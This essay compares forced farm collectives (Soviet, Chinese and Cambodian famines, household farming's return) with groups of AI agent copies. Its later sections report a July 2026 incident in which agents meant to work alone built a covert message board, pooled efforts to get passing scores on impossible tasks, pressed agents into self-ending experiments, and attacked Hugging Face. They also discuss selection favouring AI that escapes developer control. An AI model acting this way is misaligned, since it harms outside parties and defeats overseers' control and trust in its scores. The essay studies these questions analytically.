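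Lin and Yang put more weight on rules that protected the cities. Townspeople had a legal right to a grain ration, while villagers got what was left after they had delivered their quotas. In 1959 the state collected 64 million tons of grain, about 38 percent of the harvest, up from 26 percent the year before, and exported 4.2 million tons. Lin and Yang compared provinces from 1954 to 1966 and found that, during the famine, a province's death rate was about 6 percent higher if the rural share of its population was a tenth higher, and almost 5 percent higher if it had a tenth less grain per head. Neither factor made a difference in normal years.

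*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) found that villagers still had enough food on average to avoid a severe famine, and that death rates were higher in rural areas that produced more grain per person. The paper attributes this to the way the government set its quotas. Officials based them on what they expected each region to grow, took a larger share from productive regions, and could not adjust when the harvest was poor.

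Suppose each person needs 250 kilograms of grain a year, and officials expect one region to grow 400 kilograms per head and another to grow 300. They set quotas of 150 and 50 kilograms per head, which would leave both regions with exactly enough. Then both harvests fall by a quarter. The rich region grows 300 kilograms, delivers 150 and keeps 150. The poor region grows 225, delivers 50 and keeps 175, so the region that grew more food has less to eat. If officials had cut the quotas by a quarter too, both regions would have kept about 188 kilograms, which is a severe shortage but a less deadly one for the rich region.

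The example also shows how Meng and colleagues can be right even though Lin and Yang found that less grain meant more deaths. Lin and Yang compared each province with itself in other years, and in both regions of the example people go hungrier when the harvest falls. Meng and colleagues compared regions with one another. The Soviet famine had a similar pattern, since provinces that produced more grain in 1932 had no fewer deaths. Naumenko thinks that Soviet officials, too, took the most grain from the regions that usually grew the most, because they couldn't tell how little was there.

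Such mistakes are easier to make when nobody is allowed to object. When villagers who own their grain run short, they refuse to sell it, and the resulting rise in price alerts buyers in the cities to the shortage. Chinese villagers could not refuse, and officials who reported a poor harvest risked being punished as saboteurs.

### The return to household farming

The government retreated in stages. It closed the mess halls in 1961, returned small private plots to families, and by 1962 had moved most decisions about work and pay from the communes to production teams of about twenty to thirty households. A team paid its members in work points, usually a fixed number per day based on age, sex and strength, so a day of careless hoeing earned as many points as a day of careful hoeing. In a team of 25 households, a family whose extra care added 100 kilograms to the harvest could expect to get about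 4 of them.

In Anhui, which had suffered the highest death rate in 1960, provincial leaders went further and let families farm separate fields in 1961. Grain output recovered, but Mao stopped the experiment the following year.

According to the official story, the final return to household farming began in late 1978 in Xiaogang, a poor village in Anhui. Eighteen farmers met in secret, divided the team's land among their households and marked an agreement with their seals or fingerprints. Each family would deliver its share of the state quota and keep the rest of its harvest. If the authorities jailed the village's leaders, the others promised to raise the leaders' children to the age of eighteen. The next year's harvest was reportedly larger than the previous five combined.

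Some of this is doubtful. Participants have disagreed about when the meeting took place and who signed, and critics suspect that the document on display in Beijing is a later copy. Xiaogang also wasn't the first village to divide its land. Others in Anhui had done so that autumn, during a severe drought, and some provincial officials protected them. In the legend, one brave village brought about a change that many villages in fact tried at the same time, and that spread because powerful politicians allowed it. The clause about the children is believable, though, because people had been imprisoned for lesser offenses.

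Under what became the household responsibility system, villages still owned the land and families still had quotas to meet, but each family could now keep or sell everything it grew beyond its quota. About 1 percent of production teams had adopted the system by the end of 1979, 45 percent by the end of 1981 and 98 percent by the end of 1983.

Provinces switched to household farming at different speeds, and in a 1992 study Lin used these differences to estimate how much the switch had contributed to the growth in crop output. Output grew by about 42 percent between 1978 and 1984. Lin attributed almost half of this growth to household farming, which had raised productivity by about 20 percent. Most of the rest came from greater use of inputs, mainly fertiliser. Lin and Yang cite a study by McMillan, Whalley and Zhu that put the gain in productivity at 32 percent.

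The government also raised its grain prices by about a fifth in 1979, and some historians argue that irrigation works and better seeds from the commune years were only then paying off. Lin accounts for some of these influences, but provinces that switched to household farming early may have differed in ways he could not measure. Growth slowed after 1984, as one would expect if household farming had given output a large one-time boost.

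Lin and Yang regard these estimates as indirect support for the theory about the right to leave, but the estimates are better evidence that families work hard when they farm their own fields. A family has that incentive whether or not a ban on leaving had harmed its old team, so the gain would look the same if free riding had been a problem in Chinese collectives all along.

### Cambodia's attack on the family

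The Khmer Rouge, the communists who ruled Cambodia from April 1975 to January 1979, tried to collectivize more of daily life than any other government has. They marched city residents into the countryside and abolished money, markets and nearly all private property. By 1977 most people had to eat in communal halls, and the authorities punished those who picked fruit or caught fish for their own families.

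Khmer Rouge officials assigned husbands, wives and older children to separate work teams, often far apart. They taught children that they belonged to Angkar, "the Organisation", and encouraged them to inform on their parents. Officials chose marriage partners and wed couples in groups, sometimes dozens at a time. Militiamen listened at night to check that the couples had sex. Kibbutz founders also wanted to weaken the family, but they slept a few hundred metres from their children and saw them every afternoon.

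Between 1.5 and 2 million of Cambodia's roughly 8 million people died of hunger, disease, overwork or execution. The rulers had demanded three tonnes of rice per hectare, about three times the usual yield, and took rice from villages as if they had met this target. When Vietnamese troops overthrew the regime after almost four years, survivors first went looking for their relatives, walking across the country to find them. The next government organised farming in groups of ten to fifteen families, but within a few years most of these groups had gone back to household farming.

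### Separating sharing from extraction and force

Forced collectives combined shared work with heavy requisitions, bad plans and violence, so their death tolls can't be attributed to sharing alone. Comparing them with cases that lacked some of these elements helps separate the effects of each.

| Case | Shared farming | State demands for grain | Free to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
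| Soviet territory, 1918–21 | No, household farms | Seizure of all "surplus" | No collective to leave | Sown area fell by about a third, then famine |
| Soviet Union, 1932–33 | Yes | Very heavy | No | Famine |
| Soviet Union, 1936–37 | Yes | Heavy but more predictable | No | Similar harvest, no mass starvation |
| China, 1959–61 | Yes | Very heavy | No | Famine |
| China, 1962–78 | Yes, in small teams | Lower than in 1959 | No | Low productivity, no mass famine |
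| Kibbutzim before 1985 | Yes | Ordinary taxes | Yes | Living standards above the national average |

During the Russian Civil War, the Bolsheviks seized grain from peasants who still farmed as separate households. Markevich and colleagues report that these peasants sowed less in response, and that by 1921 the sown area was about 35 percent smaller than in 1916. A family that expects to lose everything beyond a bare living has no reason to grow more, whether it farms separately or in a collective. War and drought also contributed to the famine that followed, in which about five million people died.

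The harvest of 1936 supports the same conclusion. Naumenko notes that it was about as small as that of 1932, yet no mass starvation followed, although nearly all peasants belonged to collective farms. By then the state had made its demands more predictable, and families had plots to fall back on. These protections did not prevent another famine after the drought of 1946. Grain deliveries helped to cause that famine, which killed a million people or more.

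Shared farming by itself seems to have made people poorer without starving them. Lin's estimate of the gain from household farming suggests that Chinese teams produced about a sixth less than they could have with the same land and labour. This is a serious loss in a poor country, but much smaller than the fall in China's grain harvest after 1958. But sharing did contribute indirectly to the famines, because it reduced harvests, gave people a reason to slaughter their animals, and put the grain in one place where officials could take it.

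The effects of terror are harder to isolate. Deportation removed many of the ablest farmers, and fear stopped officials from reporting the truth about harvests. Fear may also have kept people in the fields. Guards can force people to turn up and can punish those who obviously do nothing, but like any foreman, they struggle to tell careful weeding from careless weeding.

A commune's survival is evidence of what its members want only if they are able to end it. Soviet collective farms lasted about sixty years, which makes them a success by Kanter's standard of twenty-five years, and they outlived most of the American communes in her sample. But when the pressure on peasants eased in 1930, more than half of the Soviet households that had joined left within months. When Poland's government stopped enforcing membership in the autumn of 1956, members dissolved more than four fifths of the country's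 collective farms, most of them by the end of that year. China's teams divided their land within about four years, although by the end officials were pressing reluctant villages to do so.

In Russia in the 1990s, by contrast, relatively few members of collective farms left when the government let them withdraw with a share of the land. Most voted to turn their farm into a company and went on working there. Some were old, and hardly anyone could borrow money to buy a tractor. Their household plots also depended on the large farm, which ploughed them, supplied feed and often maintained the village's roads and heating. After sixty years of collective farming, many people had no workable alternative, even if they had never wanted to join.

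## Would AI systems designed to act as one divide again?

Founders of communes had to work with people who already had relatives, talents and plans of their own. Developers of a group of AI systems can shape its members' goals before the group exists, and can make as many members as they like from one original. This control might prevent the problems that broke up Oneida and led the most skilled members to leave the kibbutzim, or it might only delay them. The arguments on both sides rest largely on analogies with biology and human groups. The direct evidence comes from a few experiments and one incident in July 2026, which lasted days rather than generations.

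### Copies that accept deletion

An early argument that such unity would last was about whole brain emulations, which are hypothetical programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) expected competition to favour groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

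Much of the advantage comes from deleting copies. Suppose an emulated accountant works best in the first hour after a rest. The owner saves the accountant in that state, runs a new copy for each short job, and deletes that copy when the job is done, which frees the computer for another. Shulman thought this could multiply output severalfold on short tasks. An accountant who wanted to go on living would resist being deleted, but one who cared only about the group's aims would not.

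Deletion also protects loyalty. Every copy starts with the motives of the saved original, which the owner can test beforehand in staged situations. Experience might later change a copy's values, so members agree to be deleted before that can happen. Shulman concluded that any number of copies could share stable motives and solve collective action problems without courts or police. They could even limit their own numbers, which self-interested emulations would struggle to do because each would gain by making more copies of itself until wages fell to the cost of computing. Nick Bostrom made a similar case in *Superintelligence* (2014).

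Copying AI systems would keep inherited variation among members low, the one condition on Kesebir's list that no commune can create by rule. But copies with the same motives can still have conflicting interests. If a man who wants to own a particular house is copied, he and his copy will each want it for himself. Shulman's partial answer is that a system that makes two copies of itself and cares equally about both will want the copies to care equally about each other, and can train them to do so.

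This makes the wording of the aim important for present-day AI. Twenty systems share one aim if they all try to raise the same company's profit, but they have twenty different aims if each tries to raise its own score, however similar their software is.

### How copies could come to differ

Deleting a copy after an hour also deletes what it has learned. A copy that has spent a month on a company's accounts is more useful than a fresh one, so its owner has a reason to keep it or save it as a new original. The new original also carries whatever else changed during the month. Shulman acknowledges that fierce competition could similarly push owners to adopt changes that raise output at some risk of altering their emulations' values.

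Two evolutionary biologists, Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry, and the AI researcher Luc Steels gave a broader warning in the journal *PNAS* in April 2026. In their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they suggest that AI systems that can evolve could cause a new major transition in evolution. According to the summary of their argument in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, evolution tends to produce selfish actors, and unless people control the reproduction of AI systems perfectly, selection will most strongly favour whatever escapes that control, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Cattle breeders avoided this problem because they did not select for intelligence, but AI developers do.

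A simple calculation shows how selection could undo a group of copies. Suppose one copy in a thousand changes in a way that makes it work less for the group but gets it copied 5 percent more often per round than the others. If nobody intervenes, its descendants make up half the group after about 142 rounds. If the owner deletes all the copies every fifty rounds and restarts from the original, the changed copies never exceed about 1 percent. Restarting from one copy protects the group in the way that growing from a single cell protects an animal's body. But the protection depends on which copy the owner restarts from. An owner who saves the copy that looks most productive may pick a changed one, and then every member of the new group has the fault.

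The philosopher Maarten Boudry objects, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), that selection need not produce selfishness, because the result depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he accepts that evolving computer programs have produced parasites, deception and selfish replicators, but points out that researchers kept these programs confined. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), concede that evolvable AI may still be at an early stage, and that evolution did not cause the cases so far of AI systems copying themselves. They still want early regulation, partly because people who breed a complex system have to judge it by its behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare failures.

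This dispute is mainly about the danger to people. The biological examples can only suggest whether a selfish variant would also exploit its fellow copies.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested what selection does to copies of a single language model. Each run had twenty agents, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their standing instructions. They worked on arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer. The other had no fine but charged them 1 unit for every token, or fragment of a word, that they wrote.

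The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, which they gave a reworded copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a third, neutral condition, they replaced two agents per round at random. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding agents with descendants at the end |
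|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% and 94% | 312 and 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% and 10% | 309 and 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
| Neutral | 38% and 67% | 310 and 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

The payment rules explain the direction of these changes. With a fine of 500, an agent had to be right 80 percent of the time to break even. With a charge for tokens, an agent that wrote 309 tokens a round lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth, while one that guessed in fewer than 100 tokens could survive indefinitely. The second market resembles a commune that gives everyone the same share however carelessly they work. But the agents can't have decided to shirk, because Pilgrim and colleagues never told them the rules or how they were doing.

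Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, and although the rise was not statistically significant, it suggests that the rewording itself may have favoured more careful work. The collapse in the token market happened despite this tendency, so it is the stronger evidence of selection.

The experiment shows that selection can act on differences in instructions alone, even among copies of one model. The agents shared nothing and did not interact, so it does not show a collective dividing. Selection made the token market more uniform. In eight of its ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder. Selection may therefore make a whole group of copies worse without causing conflict among them.

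### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity test, each with its own task and each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days.

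Around 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, so the incident gives some idea of how copies behave towards one another. OpenAI had meant these agents to act separately, but one researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may partly explain what followed.

Many of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, so the agents shared an interest in finding another way to get a passing score. They divided up the work, and one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of thirty randomly sampled agents had received work that could be traced back to it. The agents also developed rules for shared equipment. An agent could claim ownership of a file, post HOLD to stop others from changing it, or veto a proposal.

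Some agents followed these rules closely. One that wanted to replace another agent's missing file looked up how others had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and acted only when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. Another agent asked for consent to email a stranger and dropped the plan after a veto. But the rules sometimes failed. One agent allowed about forty seconds for vetoes before going ahead with a risky proposal, and another found its work overwritten despite a HOLD. At least one agent judged the attack on Hugging Face malicious and stayed out of it. The same software, with different tasks and memories, therefore produced both obedience and refusal.

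Some agents also volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances but would give the others useful information. One experiment permanently ended a run, and other agents posted warnings not to repeat it. An agent called KAM1196A promised to take part in such an experiment, writing "We should obey collective" in its recorded reasoning, but then tried to put it off for two hours. It apparently went ahead after another agent pressed it to keep its promise.

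Many of these volunteers had little to lose because they had nearly used up their computing budgets or believed the scoring system would disqualify them anyway. Suppose an experiment would raise the chance of passing by one percentage point for each of 300 other agents, or three extra passes on average. An agent that sacrifices its own chance of passing to run the experiment gives up 0.02 of a pass if that chance was 2 percent, and 0.6 if it was 60 percent. The group gains in both cases, but a sacrifice by the first agent is weak evidence of what the second would do. The agent that first proposed one such experiment decided not to run it because it judged the risk to its own task too great for the likely benefit.

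Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. According to the analysts, 97 sought information about how the test was scored, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 showed a wish to help their peers or the collective. The categories overlap, and the researchers did not check the classifications in detail. Still, most of these agents seem to have cooperated because they had the same goal, and only a minority expressed anything like loyalty.

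The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that the analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying and may have exaggerated how well those agents coordinated. Grinbaum (2026) also points out in *The Hermon Moment* that an agent's recorded reasoning does not necessarily reflect what caused its behaviour.

Grinbaum calls the group "the Board" and considers it more than a crowd, because its rules and projects outlasted the agents that started them, and agents that joined later treated those rules as reasons to act. But it had no fixed membership and no single procedure for making decisions, so Grinbaum does not consider it a full corporate agent like a company.

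### The human causes, one by one

Whether what divides human groups has a counterpart among AI systems depends on how the AI group is formed. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* contrasts evolutionary transitions that merge independent lineages with those whose parts arise within one lineage. By analogy, several owners can link AI systems that already work for them, or one developer can build every member from the same model and give them all the same aim.

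AI members built by one developer have no outside options in the usual sense, since a copy cannot take a job in the city and keep the salary. In this way a copy is more like a Soviet collective farmer than a kibbutz member, and its managers also never see departures that would warn them of problems. An assigned task can still act as an outside option, as it did for the agent that protected its own score.

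In a merged group, the owners have alternatives to staying even if the systems do not. For example, two firms might pool trading systems that would earn 140 and 60 separately, and split the proceeds equally. If pooling adds 20 in total, each firm gets 110, and the first firm does better to withdraw. The group would then divide even if the systems cooperated perfectly. The firms could avoid this by sharing unequally, as most kibbutzim eventually did. Shulman's proposal for rival states leaves their aims separate. Joint teams, with copies from each side, would inspect everyone for treaty violations, and each copy could raise the alarm independently.

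Hidden effort should be a smaller problem, because a developer can record everything an agent writes, and no commune could watch its members so closely. But someone still has to review the records, which can take a lot of computing. In the OpenAI incident, many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days to have AI analysts review them. The analysts made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time.

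Experiments on free riding among language models have produced mixed results. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had models play a repeated public-goods game, in which each player gains by keeping money that would do the group more good if shared. Some models cooperated throughout, but reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, often became free riders. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents could give resources to one another. After each of ten generations, the more successful half survived and passed advice to newcomers. Cooperation grew among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase among those built on Gemini 1.5.

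All these models are much older than the ones in the OpenAI incident, where Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free riding. The agents on the message board also had less reason to hold back, because an agent that posts a discovery can still use it, while a player who gives away money no longer has it. A public-goods game gives every player a separate payoff, so it is a better model of systems with different owners than of systems built to serve one aim.

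Kin loyalty has no obvious counterpart among copies, which have no children to provide for and are all equally closely related. Factions could still form around something else that only some members share. On the message board, agents that had the same task called one another "exact duplicates" and sometimes formed teams. The agent that founded the board passed its accumulated notes to a newcomer with the same task. This looks a little like inheritance, but the notes were most useful to an agent with that task, and agents also freely shared discoveries with strangers. Linked systems from different owners may be more partial, because their developers trained them to favour a particular customer.

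AI systems don't choose the group they are built for, so in a sense every generation resembles the children born at Oneida. But those children wanted things their parents had not intended, while a new copy of an AI system starts with the original's dispositions. Agents that joined the message board late quickly adopted its projects. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part, most of them soon after they found the board. After the original period of activity, another wave of agents found the old messages and adopted a method earlier agents had devised for proving who had written what.

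The second generation more closely resembles a new model, trained on different data, that joins or replaces the old one. Its developers would have to give it the same aims again and might fail. This is still an analogy, because a few days of messages cannot show what happens when one model replaces another.

Copies begin with equal ability but may have unequal resources. On the message board, some agents had budgets that let them run for days, while others had almost run out. Recruiters sought out agents with little budget left and urged them to take on the experiments that could end their runs. Brain drain also requires a capable member that wants a larger share for itself and can get it elsewhere. A group built around one aim has no such member unless training or selection produces one. In a merged group, the owner of the most capable system has the same reason to leave as the kibbutz engineer.

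### When a group counts as one agent

These comparisons assume that an observer can tell whether a group is acting as one. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond propose a formal test in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026). They count a group as a collective agent if an observer can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal. The test does not depend on the members' feelings or on whether they think of themselves as a group.

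The test starts with a single decision-maker. Let *c* stand for the context, meaning how everything else in the situation works, including the other agents' policies. Let *U* be a measure of how well things turn out by some standard. A system is an agent pursuing *U* if, for every context *c*, it adopts a policy *s* that makes

E[*U* | *s*, *c*],

the expected value of *U*, as large as possible. By this definition a stone is an agent that values all outcomes equally, since every policy is then as good as any other. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore also require that the system behave differently in at least two contexts.

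One way to test whether a group is a single agent is to compare two causal models of it. The detailed model shows each member's decision separately, and the simple one replaces the members with a single decision-maker. The group counts as one agent if the simple model faithfully summarizes the detailed one, so that it correctly predicts the effects of a change in circumstances.

The main example is a common type of learning program with two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and is trained only to predict accurately. The actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Suppose action A brings a reward of 5 and action B brings 8, but the critic at first predicts 7 for A and 6 for B. The actor picks A and receives 5, so the critic lowers its prediction for A to 5. The actor then switches to B and receives 8. Neither part aims at reward itself, yet together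 they behave like one agent that seeks as much reward as possible. If the critic had first predicted 4 for B, the actor would have stayed with A, and the pair would not have behaved like such an agent.

Members of a group can therefore act as one without sharing a goal, if their separate goals fit together. But copies of an AI system with matching goals can fail to act as one. In the envelope game that kibbutz members played, a copy that treats the other's choice as fixed gains by taking more, so two such copies may end up with 50 shekels each. If each copy instead reasons that the other will choose exactly as it does, it expects 75 − 0.5*x* shekels from taking *x*, so both take nothing and receive 75 each.

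In the second case only, the copies act like a single agent that wants the largest total. Jørgensen and colleagues show that a group can fail their test under the usual definition of rationality, in which everyone takes the others' policies as given, but pass it under another definition. They suggest that other definitions may be especially relevant to AI agents that interact with copies of themselves or can inspect one another's software. They also measure how far different voting rules turn voters into a collective agent, so whether a group acts as one can be a matter of degree.

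The range of contexts is the important part of the test for a group that might divide later. If wages for engineers double in Tel Aviv, a model that treats a kibbutz as one agent maximising its members' total income predicts that the kibbutz will send more engineers to work there and pool their salaries. If the engineers resign from the kibbutz instead, the model fails, although it may have predicted the kibbutz's behaviour well for fifty years. A group of AI systems could likewise act as one in every situation its developers have tried and divide in one they have not. Wijk and colleagues did not apply this kind of test to the message board, but the overwritten files and ignored holds are the sort of behaviour that a single-agent model would fail to predict.

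Such groups may become much larger. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large collectives of AI agents as one of four routes by which AI could surpass organisations of people. It conservatively estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by three-quarters each year. If that continued for a decade, the money that runs 1,200 agents today would run more than a billion. A fault that arises in one copy in a million would probably be absent from a group of 1,200, but it would affect more than a thousand copies in the larger group.
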